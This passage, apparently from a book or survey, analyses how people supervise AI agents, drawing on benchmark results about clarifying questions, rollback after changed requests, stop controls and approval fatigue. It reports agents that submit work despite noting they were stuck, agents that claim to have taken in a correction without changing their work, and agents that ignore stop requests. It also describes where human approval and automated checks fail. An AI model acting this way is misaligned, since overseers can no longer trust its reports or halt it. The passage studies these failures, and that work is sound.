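Postponing at once works best because nobody has to sit through the first five minutes. An agent that considers a delay only after its question has gone unanswered would miss this option, so it makes sense to plan the whole sequence beforehand. Planning ahead would also have prevented the 50 short delays, since one long delay annoys people much less.

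No strategy is best in every situation. Scerri and colleagues show that a delay is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate. The extra time is wasted if the person almost never replies, and unnecessary if she nearly always replies quickly. They also show that for any number of delays, there is some situation in which exactly that number is best.

### The second version in daily use

For the second version of Friday, the researchers modelled the problem as a Markov decision process. The model lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what follows, and a reward for each result. Solving it gives the best action for every situation. The model for one meeting had 2,800 situations. The penalty for postponing rose each time, and a fourth postponement was effectively forbidden.

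Ten people used this system heavily from June to December 2000, and their Friday agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes on its own. The group also used auctions to choose presenters for seven research meetings, and the agents settled five of the auctions without a person. None of the earlier disasters happened again, and the remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as passing a decision to the user a few minutes too early.

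This is encouraging, but it isn't a controlled comparison. The researchers were the users and also judged whether Friday had decided sensibly. The calculated values show why the first version failed. For a small meeting with the user in her office, deciding alone was worth 14.8, asking first and then deciding if she didn't answer was worth 41.9, and asking and waiting indefinitely was worth −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, deciding alone and asking first were both worth 14.6, because she was unlikely to answer in time.

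Scerri and colleagues also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. In 70% of cases, the best strategy was to pass the decision on more than once. In other tests, they varied how much harm postponing a meeting would do and counted the situations in which Friday would ask its user. Friday would ask in the most situations when the harm was moderate. When the harm was small, Friday could postpone the meeting without much risk, and when it was very large, postponing was clearly the wrong choice.

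In the auctions, conditions varied so little that the same strategy was nearly always best, so the researchers replaced the decision process with three lines of code that asked the team leader and, after a while, decided. An organizer whose agent always asks the same kind of question may not need anything more elaborate.

The users adjusted to Friday as well. Some came to meetings a minute or two early so that their agent wouldn't decide they were late and postpone the meeting. This probably improved punctuality, but the designers hadn't intended users to work around their agents.

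### Limits that users could set

Users wanted guarantees even when the agent's calculations were good. Scerri and colleagues gave them a tool for setting safety constraints, which forbid or require certain actions or situations. Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. A user who knew she would always answer from her desk could forbid Friday to decide without her while she was there.

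If a user's constraints rule out every action in some situation, the software also forbids that situation and any earlier action that might lead to it. By contrast, Myers and Morley's interpreter checked a permission requirement only when the agent was about to act, so the agent might already have no acceptable option left by then.

Applying all ten of the users' constraints at once removed 1,180 of 2,760 situations in one version of the model and cut computing time by 28%, but left a great many strategies to choose from. The constraints prevented the outcomes people minded most, and the calculation made the remaining decisions.

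### Whether language models notice what is missing

Whether a language-model agent asks depends on its training, instructions and harness, not normally on calculated thresholds or expected utilities. Researchers study this by removing information from a task and observing whether the agent asks for it.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with 500 problem reports from real software projects, all detailed enough for an expert to work from. They had a language model rewrite each one as a vague summary. Agents received either version and could question a second model, which played the user and had the full report. When their instructions didn't mention questions, the agents almost never asked any. The researchers then tried instructions that ranged from neutrally mentioning that the agents could ask questions to strongly stating that questions were critical to success.

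| Model | Neutral: missed | Neutral: needless | Strong: missed | Strong: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

"Missed" is the share of vague reports for which the agent asked no questions, and "needless" is the share of complete reports for which it asked anyway. Strong encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything. In Horvitz's terms, the encouragement lowered the threshold for asking without improving the estimate of whether a question was necessary. Deepseek unexpectedly asked less when encouraged more. Only Sonnet 4 both missed fewer gaps and asked fewer needless questions.

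In a separate test, the researchers required every agent to ask questions. All of them solved significantly more of the vague reports, up to 74% more than without asking. Sonnet 4's success rate on these reports reached 89% of its rate on full reports.

The questions varied in quality. Llama asked questions such as "Are there any existing workarounds?", which yielded little information. Deepseek asked about details of the code that the person reporting a problem often wouldn't know. The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information from about four questions per report as Qwen 3 Coder got from six. Fewer questions would probably matter more to a real organizer than to the simulated user, which didn't tire of answering.

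### Gaps that appear during the work

*Ambig-SWE* looked for questions only in the first three turns. Many gaps in a request aren't visible that early. For example, the workshop agent can't know that the college has two rooms called "the library" until it opens the booking page.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 programming and database tasks around such gaps. Each task contains three to five "blockers", which are pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. The agent can discover most of them only as it works. A tool called ask_human gives the missing information if the agent's question is about a blocker, and otherwise replies only that the question is irrelevant. *Recall* is the share of blockers the agent asks about, and *precision* is the share of its questions that are about a blocker. These are the results for the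 database tasks, with three attempts at each.

| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

No model solved more than 10% of the software tasks when it had to ask. The drop looks large partly because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four blockers would find all four in only 14% of attempts. Someone with a real task might get most of what she wanted from an agent that found three. The low recall is still a weakness, especially in the GPT models.

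When Opus 4.6 could read the task but not explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. This drop is strong evidence against having an agent ask all its questions at the start. When they failed, the GPT models mostly proceeded on wrong assumptions without noticing that information was missing, while Opus 4.6 often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

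An agent is least likely to ask about a rule it doesn't need in order to finish its task. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 tasks and made the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. It tested all 20 combinations of five models and four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. With full information, agents completed 77.0% of the tasks and nearly always kept to the constraints. When the constraints were missing, they completed 77.5%, but every completed run broke at least one of the missing constraints.

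Huang and colleagues estimated how much questions could help by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result under full information. Success rose by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only about 3 when constraints were ambiguous or missing, because the agents seldom asked. An agent arranging a workshop gets stuck without a date, but it can sign the contract without knowing that the organizer wants to see it first, and she will mind even if she forgot to say so. The organizer should therefore state her limits first when she writes instructions and leave the agent to ask about the rest.

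The harness also mattered more than the model. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of underspecified runs on average, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Results for a model in one harness may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model behaves in another.

### Noticing without asking

An agent can recognize that a question is ambiguous and still guess at an answer. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, general-knowledge questions, some of them ambiguous, such as who played Annie, without specifying which film. When asked whether such a question was ambiguous, most models often recognized that it was. When given only the question, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie attribute this to training that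 rewards answers, which is plausible. But the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition was just a tendency to say yes.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as the period, the place or a technical term from research questions, then gave the questions to three agents that write long reports. The agents usually didn't mention that anything was missing. Their reports met the original need less well, but the citations supported the claims as well as before. Checking the sources therefore wouldn't show a reader that a report had answered a different question from hers.

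When the agents noticed a gap, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, those reports lost more quality than reports whose agents had noticed nothing. Agents probably notice the worst gaps most easily, and these are also the hardest to fill by guessing, so the result doesn't mean that stating assumptions does harm. A stated assumption at least lets the reader see where the report went wrong, though only after the agent has written it.

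### Training an agent to ask

Instructions alone don't seem to teach a model when and how to ask for clarification. In experiments by Li, Wu and Meng (*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, 2026), prompted models either asked about every request or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. The researchers instead trained a model with separate rewards for when to ask and how to ask. They scored each question by how much the user's reply raised the probability that a fixed reference model gave to the correct answer, so a polite question that brought in no new information earned no reward.

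Trinh and colleagues also used rewards to train a model with 32 billion parameters. The model received +0.3 for each question about a blocker, −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward based on the share of blockers it had found. After training, it asked better questions on new tasks and solved more of those tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved performance on software tasks, and training only on software tasks improved performance on database tasks. This suggests that the models had learned something general about when information is missing. The test sets were small, with 30 tasks in each field.

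### Where the utilities would come from

Those rewards function as utilities. If a question has probability *p* of being about a blocker, its expected immediate reward is positive when 0.3*p* > 0.1 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.25. The reward at the end lowers the threshold further. The developers have decided for every future user that a useful question does three times as much good as a useless one does harm. That ratio may be about right for a programmer at her desk but quite wrong for an organizer who is giving a lecture.

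Horvitz's thresholds raise the same question. LookOut came with default utilities, which users could replace with their own, or they could set the two thresholds directly. Setting thresholds is easier, but it still implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Someone who lets an agent act only when the probability that she wants the action is above 0.9 is treating an unwanted action as nine times as bad as a missed opportunity, even if she hasn't thought of it that way.

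Another approach is to measure how much each kind of missing information reduces an agent's success. *Asking What Matters* (2026) does this for programming tasks and uses the results to build its training reward for questions. This works where a program can check success. It doesn't work for planning a workshop, because nobody has data on many earlier workshops with and without a vegetarian option to compare.

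An agent could also learn from its supervisor's behavior how bad each mistake would be. The first version of Friday used a similar approach, but it failed on rare, serious mistakes. A user may reschedule small meetings every week but never cancel one with the director, so her record gives little evidence of how bad that would be. Scerri and colleagues instead set values for the seriousness of mistakes by hand. They found that moderate changes to most of these values made little difference to Friday's decisions in their office, but warned that decisions elsewhere could be much more sensitive to them.

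For some decisions, the organizer can roughly estimate the stakes in money. Suppose a question takes five euros' worth of her time, she answers promptly, and a deposit on the wrong room would lose 2,000 euros. If *p* is the agent's confidence that the room is right, it should pay without asking only if (1 − *p*) × 2,000 < 5, which means it must be more than 99.75% sure. If the wrong font on the name badges would cost ten euros to fix, the agent needs to be only more than 50% sure, so a single setting such as "ask when uncertain" can't cover both decisions.

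A question is also a greater burden on the organizer when she has received many others that day. Scerri and colleagues considered one decision at a time, but acknowledged that a person who is handed many decisions is less likely to reply quickly to any of them. Ten agents could each ask a question that is worth asking by itself, and together leave her with too many to answer.

Well-chosen utilities don't help if the agent's estimate of *p* is wrong. The GPT models in Trinh and colleagues' tests failed mostly because they were confident in something false. An agent that is 99.9% sure of the wrong room would pass the organizer's threshold and pay the deposit. Requiring permission for a few expensive actions is safer, because the agent then has to ask however sure it is.

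## Changing or stopping a task under way

Even an agent that asks good questions may have to change its work, because its supervisor may later want something different. Suppose the workshop agent has booked the college for 12 and 13 May and invited 40 people when the organizer learns that the director can't come until a week later. She can change the date in the agent's notes with one message, but somebody also has to correct the college's booking and the 40 invitations.

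### Pausing, taking over, and changing values or rules

The organizer can intervene without ending the whole task. Herrmann's *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) uses "intervention" to mean a temporary change to what an automated system does, after which the system returns to its normal behavior. After an emergency stop, by contrast, somebody has to restart the system. One of Herrmann's examples is the brake assistant in trucks. It sometimes brakes for cars that merge just ahead, so some drivers switch it off and occasionally forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the assistant for a set time would avoid this.

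Interventions also differ from permanent changes, which carry over to later tasks. Someone who turns the knob on an office coffee machine to get more water for one cup is intervening, but if the setting stays, that person has reconfigured the machine and the next user gets weak coffee.

Herrmann ranks interventions on six levels by how much planning they require from the person. The first three cover most of what an organizer might do during a task.

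| Intervention | Level | In the workshop | What she also has to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 1 | "Hold the invitations until the director replies" | When the agent resumes |
| Take over | 2 | She rings the college and negotiates the price herself | How the agent learns what she agreed |
| Change a parameter | 3 | She cuts the budget to 18,000 euros | Whether existing bookings still fit |
| Change a rule | 3 | She allows Sunday travel for this workshop | When the exception ends |

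Parameters and rules are at the same level, but the effect of a new parameter is usually easier to foresee. It replaces a value the agent already uses, whereas a new rule may affect choices that the agent hasn't reached and the organizer hasn't thought about. She can also easily leave a rule in place too long. If she writes "Sunday travel is fine" in the instruction file for one workshop, it will still be there for the next.

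At the higher levels, the person tries a change to see what happens, changes how the system will handle future cases, or adjusts several processes that affect each other. Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test them. The order is plausible but won't hold in every case, since an hour of haggling with the college takes more effort than typing a new budget.

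### What a change of mind costs

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) say in *Revisable by Design* that today's agents treat a request as a transaction, in which the user submits it and then either waits for a result that may be wrong or interrupts and loses the progress so far. They want agents to incorporate changes mid-task. They divide an agent's state into its context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, and the state of the outside world. Whether the outside world can be restored depends on what the agent has done, so they sort actions into four classes.

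| Class | Effect on the world | Example | If it conflicts with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (I) | None | Reading a web page | There is nothing to undo |
| Reversible (R) | The agent can undo it exactly | Creating a file | The agent undoes it, usually cheaply |
| Compensable (K) | The agent can only make up for it | Sending an email, or booking a ticket that has a cancellation fee | Somebody bears the cost of the correction |
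| Irreversible (X) | Nothing makes up for it at an acceptable price | A settled payment, or deleting the only copy of some data | The agent can't fully meet the revised request |

"Idempotent" usually describes an action that has no further effect when repeated, such as setting a date in a calendar, but here it covers only actions that change nothing. Compensation comes from database research, which has long dealt with transactions too lengthy to undo in one step.

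The cost of adapting to a change is the cost of compensation plus the cost of abandoned work:

AdaptCost = *C*(compensation) + *C*(waste)

To keep this low, Zhai and colleagues propose that the agent roll back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the change, keeping all earlier steps. Their program is called the Revision Absorber.

1. It goes through the actions so far in order. For each compensable or irreversible one, it asks a language model whether the action still fits the revised request, and it stops at the first that doesn't.
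2. From that action onward, it undoes every reversible action and compensates for every compensable one. Irreversible actions go to a separate fallback procedure.
3. It cuts the agent's context back to the same point, and the agent plans the rest of the task again.

This is the best place to cut because cutting later would keep an action that conflicts with the change, and cutting earlier would discard more work and require at least as much compensation.

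### A new date after the invitations have gone out

Suppose the organizer moves the workshop to 19 and 20 May when the agent has taken these seven steps.

| Step | Action | Class | Fits the new date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for venues | Idempotent | Yes |
| 2 | Saves the guest list | Reversible | Yes |
| 3 | Books the college for 12 and 13 May | Compensable, 150 euros to cancel | No |
| 4 | Emails 40 invitations | Compensable, by another email | No |
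| 5 | Orders name badges without a date | Compensable, 60 euros to cancel | Yes |
| 6 | Drafts the program of talks | Reversible | Yes |
| 7 | Buys a speaker a non-refundable train ticket for 90 euros | Irreversible | No |

The earliest conflict is at step 3, so the agent keeps steps 1 and 2. It cancels the booking, tells the guests that the old date is off, cancels the badges and deletes the draft program. The 90 euros spent on the train ticket are lost. The agent then plans the remaining steps again, and probably orders the same badges and writes much the same program.

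A sensible human assistant would rebook the college, correct the invitations, buy another ticket, and leave the badges and program alone. That would lose 240 euros, compared with 300 under the rule. The proof doesn't exclude this cheaper repair, because it compares only places to cut and assumes that the agent discards everything after the cut. Cutting back the context also removes whatever the agent has learned since step 2, such as a guest's reply that she uses a wheelchair. A full restart would also lose 300 euros, so the rule's only advantage here is that the agent doesn't have to repeat the search and the guest list.

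The labels also need some judgement. By the definitions, the wasted ticket means the agent can't fully meet the revised request, but an organizer with money left in the budget would buy another. The label also stays the same no matter how much the cost of compensation rises over time.

Zhai and colleagues also conclude that a run of *n* steps contains, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* steps with unavoidable losses, where ρ is the share of the agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible. But this assumes that the share of risky tools, those that are neither idempotent nor reversible, equals the share of steps that use them. If four of the workshop agent's ten tools are risky, the formula gives at least 40 such steps in a run of 100. The agent might well search and read 95 times and use the risky tools only five times, and even those five steps would cause losses only if they conflicted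 with the change.

The paper's main conclusion is that an agent's flexibility is limited by how reversible its actions are. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is still useful advice, because better planning doesn't make it possible to unsend an email. The organizer can ask for a free provisional hold on the room, have the agent save the invitations as drafts until the director has confirmed, and leave non-refundable purchases until last.

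### How the rule did in StreamBench

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, which uses simulated tools and has three scenarios of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. The main experiment had 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, 144 for each of seven methods of responding to a change. Another instance of a DeepSeek model scored each result from 1 to 5 by comparing the emails, bookings and payments with the revised request. These are the averages for five of the seven methods.

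| Response to the change | Quality | Wasted steps | Total steps | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew of it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 | 77.1 |
| Rollback rule | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 136.8 |
| Full restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 | 116.6 |
| Change added to the request, no rollback | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 | 137.0 |
| Change ignored | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 | 110.0 |

The rule wasted 14.6 times fewer steps than a full restart, but it took only 9% fewer steps in total and used 17% more tokens. The difference in quality was small enough to be due to chance. The count of wasted steps is hard to interpret. It is supposed to cover steps taken before the change and then discarded, but in one published run the restart discarded nine such steps and the recorded waste was 17.

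The experiment also couldn't show the rule's main weakness, because each change arrived immediately after the agent's first risky action and directly contradicted it. The agent had taken no later steps, so the rule had to discard only one step. The workshop agent, by contrast, had already ordered badges and drafted a program. In further tests with a scripted stand-in for the language model, the rule's waste rose to about two steps when the change came after all the risky actions, compared with about eight for a restart.

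It isn't clear how much the rollback improved quality either. It helped most when the change tightened a limit, such as a budget cap. In those cases it scored 2.72, compared with 1.92 for simply adding the change to the request. The two scored about the same when the change added a requirement, and the same or nearly the same at three of the four levels of ρ. The breakdown by ρ doesn't match the overall averages, because adding the change scores 2.78 overall but 2.78, 2.92, 2.96 and 3.70 at the four levels. With the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule scored 2.07, ignoring the change scored 2.08 and a full restart scored 2.48. A weaker agent may need the fresh start because it otherwise has to turn a half-finished plan into a coherent new one.

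### Whether agents take in the change

The rule checks only compensable and irreversible actions. If the saved guest list had the old date at the top, the rule would leave it there, and the agent would have to notice the date when it planned the remaining steps. Agents often miss such leftovers. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied this with InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on five websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. They rewrote each task so that the user begins with a faulty request and corrects it partway through. The correction can be an addition, which supplies a missing detail, a revision, which fixes a mistake, or a retraction, which removes an unnecessary condition. By default, it arrived 60% of the way through the agent's run on the faulty request. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model then completed.

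| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 | 54 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 41 | 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 | 26 | 30 |
| Qwen3 | 27 | 26 | 28 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 | 18 | 19 |

The models clearly used the corrections. Without them, Opus 4.5 completed only 13% of the addition tasks, 2% of the revision tasks and 30% of the retraction tasks. But no run gave the agent the right request from the start, so the scores don't show how many of the failures the interruptions caused. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

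In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user changed the starting point to Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's search form, so it reported the time difference for the wrong route. In a successful run, it changed the form and recalculated both routes before answering. An agent that tells an organizer "Understood, the workshop is now on 19 May" may therefore not have changed the booking.

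Most agents that adapted did so quickly. On the addition tasks, Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of them within ten actions of the correction and 55% within 30. If an agent is still confused after ten actions, sending another message will probably help more than waiting.

Zou and colleagues also varied when the correction arrived and concluded that weaker models cope worse with late corrections, when they have more old work to reconcile. Opus 4.5 improved from 47% when the correction came 20% of the way through the run to 57% when it came 80% of the way through. The evidence for the weaker models is doubtful because the published figures for Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical on every website at three of the four correction points. At least one set is probably a copying error.

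The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends sending non-urgent changes as queued messages, which the agent reads once its running tool calls finish. An interruption discards the rest of the current turn, and the agent may have to work out again what it already knew. The handbook also suggests telling the agent that it doesn't need to restart. A queued message suits a change like "put the cheapest venues first". It would be a poor way to change the date while a tool is sending the invitations, because the agent would read the message only after the tool had sent them all.

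### Choosing where a person can step in

A correction costs least just before the agent commits itself, so a supervisor benefits from knowing when that will be. Wang and colleagues, whose steerability score compares what an agent does after an intervention with what it should have done, also propose a measure of whether the agent offers control points in the right places. They divide a run into segments, each with a control point such as a choice between two approaches or a request for confirmation. They then compare this division with a reference division based on an expert's demonstration:

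*S*(structural) = sim(𝒢, 𝒢*)

where 𝒢 is the agent's division and 𝒢* the expert's. An experienced event planner might stop before choosing the venue, before inviting anyone and before paying. An agent that asked for confirmation at every web page and then paid the deposit unprompted would score badly, although it had given the organizer far more chances to intervene.

Neither score includes the cost of the intervention, so an agent that switches venues perfectly after paying a deposit scores as well as one that switches before paying. Developers could combine the two ideas by putting control points just before compensable and irreversible actions. Wang and colleagues point out that agents still have no principled way to identify meaningful control points, but a list of an agent's risky tools would be a reasonable start.

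If an agent writes down its plan before acting, a person can change the plan before it has affected anything. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this with AMBIPOM, a program that shows a plan as a graph of subtasks assigned to different agents. Users can describe a change to the whole plan or to a selected part, edit the graph by hand, or have a language model merge or split subtasks. Thirteen people from an industrial research lab each corrected faulty plans for eight questions, such as finding the average tuition at the top universities. They had all these tools for half the questions, and only messages about the whole plan and basic manual edits for the other half.

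Most people combined the methods, typically describing a broad change in words and then fixing details by hand. Manual edits gave the most control but took effort, while asking for a new version of the whole plan was easy but risky, "like rolling a dice". Automatic merging and splitting was a popular compromise. The extra tools reduced mental effort and the number of messages, but people produced slightly better plans with the basic tools. With 13 participants, this difference may be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that more ways to edit lead to better plans.

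Ten of the 13 participants inspected the plan before running anything, and the other three ran it early and used the failures as a guide. As the sessions went on, participants trusted the automatic edits more, checked less, and began to accept results that merely looked plausible. Some sessions lasted almost three hours, and He and colleagues attribute the decline to fatigue.

They also tested how well a language model repairs plans, using 1,150 deliberately broken plans. Rewriting only the selected part necessarily left the rest of the plan intact, but on math problems the repaired plans gave the right answer only 55% of the time, compared with 84% when the model rewrote the whole plan. For repairs that required a new subtask, the figures were 13% and 86%. Showing the model the full plan while it rewrote only part of it raised the overall figure from 55% to 66%. A complete rewrite therefore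 seems better before the agent starts. Once half the plan has run, a complete rewrite may also change steps the agent has already taken, in which case the organizer must again pay for compensation.

Some tools let a person return to an earlier step of a run. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 experienced users of programming agents. They found that letting an agent continue after a mistake risked spreading the error, while restarting threw away work that people had already checked. Their program, VibeTrace, shows the run as a graph and lets the user start a new branch from any earlier step, with a correction. This is easier for the user than a general rollback rule because she chooses the step. Branching works well for code, but if the user started a new branch of the workshop run from a step before the invitations were sent, the guests would still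 have them.

### Why stopping takes more than halting

The harness can halt a language-model agent without the model's cooperation by not calling the model again. A message asking the agent to stop works only if the agent complies, and agents don't always comply. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial voice agents by having users withdraw one of several requests partway through. Four of the agents dropped the withdrawn request in 85% to 95% of cases, and the fifth did so in only 40%.

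Halting the model still leaves its work half done. Suppose the organizer presses stop when the agent has sent 23 of the 40 invitations. If she is calling the workshop off, somebody must write to the 23 people already invited, and will need a record of who they are. If she only wants to reconsider the program, it may be better to let the agent send the other 17 first, so that nobody feels left out.

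*Handling abort commands for household kitchen robots* (2024) distinguishes dropping a task, which involves no clean-up, from aborting it, which includes a plan for what to do next. A robot that drops the task of making soup may leave the stove on. Aborting a task also has to cover its subgoals. For example, an agent that aborts organizing a workshop should also stop arranging the catering. For belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, Yorke-Smith, Harland and colleagues define suspending, resuming and aborting as separate operations on goals and plans. Suspending a task may also need preparation. If a college is holding a room for the workshop until Friday, an agent told to pause on Thursday should first ask for an extension or tell the organizer about the deadline.

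TIGER's developers wrote such clean-up steps by hand, but a language-model agent can often improvise them. This is convenient when the organizer has simply changed her mind. If she stopped the agent because it was sending the guests strange messages, she shouldn't let it write the apologies. She will need the record of its actions to write them herself.

Other agents may also keep working. Some products document no stop control, and in others one command doesn't stop everything. According to GitHub's guide to Copilot CLI, a programming agent, pressing Escape twice cancels the running command if there is one, otherwise the current response, and stops background agents only if there is neither. In Claude Code, Anthropic provides a separate keyboard command for stopping background agents, which the user must press twice within three seconds. Anthropic explains in another guide that sessions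 a user has sent to the background keep running after she closes the view that lists them. This is useful for long jobs, but a user who closes the view could easily believe she had stopped the agents.

A stop command may not take effect immediately. In Copilot CLI, Control-C cancels the current operation without asking for confirmation, but a file write in progress still finishes so that the file isn't corrupted. If the user has queued further messages, each press first removes one of them, so a user with three queued messages must press Control-C four times to stop the agent.

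After a halt, the user of either product can rewind by picking one of her earlier messages and restoring the conversation to that point, with or without the files. Anthropic warns that rewinding in Claude Code restores only files the agent changed with its editing tools. It doesn't undo changes made by commands the agent ran, and it usually misses those made by its subagents. Copilot CLI skips files over 10 megabytes and files that the user has edited since. GitHub contradicts this last point later in the same guide, where it warns that rewinding also reverts the user's own edits and deletes any new files. Until GitHub resolves this, anyone with unsaved work in the folder can protect it by copying it before rewinding.

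## How well people supervise agents in practice

A supervisor can refuse, correct or stop an agent only if she notices that something is wrong. Whether she notices depends on what the agent reports, how much of it she reads, and how well she knows the work.

### What supervisors see

In TRAC, the supervisor could adjust the detail and timing of her agents' reports and choose which events triggered them. TIGER's agents reported the results of their tasks, problems in carrying them out, and general news such as storm damage. Myers and Morley expected a supervisor to want regular, detailed reports at first, while she was getting an overall picture. In a crisis, they expected her to want immediate news of a few activities and only summaries of the rest, because by then she would know the situation.

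Programming agents now show users the commands they run, the files they change and often a trace of the model's reasoning. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of those surveyed, 74% said they reviewed an agent's changes by hand, and 67% said they checked its reasoning or logs. But 42% of those who answered the later questions said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading the agent's reasoning because they were tired, short of time or overloaded with information. One interviewee felt that following the reasoning closely turned a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

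This output can still leave out what people want to know. In the same survey, 58% wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, and 46% wanted to see more clearly what it had accessed. One interviewee couldn't tell what subagents were doing or which instructions they were using. Few people seem to keep such records themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions.

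### Approving one action at a time

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people have to click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

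The 97% approval rate is consistent with careful supervision, since a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. The contrast with plans is more informative, but users can reject a harmless plan because it isn't what they want. Users' settings are stronger evidence of carelessness. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, in most cases broad enough to allow almost any command.

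To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded each tester's decision, and Anthropic compared these decisions with those of its automated check on the same commands.

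| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the check caught 937 (89%). Using both would have caught only six more than the check alone. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same.

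This is good evidence that a prompt alone doesn't make people read what they are approving, but it is a poor estimate of how often a developer would let an agent delete her own company's database. The testers had no work of their own to lose and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered much. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual.

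The decline during the session is also less certain than it looks, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the figures therefore compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's position was random, and testers who went through 50 prompts before seeing it may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic also doesn't report the study's false alarm rate, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

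Surveys suggest that people are not very careful in their own work either. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, such as reading secret files and running destructive commands. They found that 64% of respondents often approved at least one type without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. For six of the seven types, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than the others did. High stakes evidently don't guarantee care, although the answers are self-reported and the survey can't explain the difference.

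A shell command is hard to judge at a glance, so clearer prompts might help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, with prompts that described each action in plain language. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task.

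| Who decides | Average prompts | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model screens actions and refers some to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In the second group, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. In the third group, participants set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and access to private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. An "ask" rule is a permission requirement in Myers and Morley's sense, and it protects the supervisor only if she judges the requests well.

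Some of these approvals were probably sincere. About 90% of the people the assistant asked let it call the airport to confirm the flight, which wasn't part of the task but does little harm. No real money or data was involved. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the third group, so that group's lower score is weaker evidence than a fully randomized comparison would give.

### From approving to monitoring

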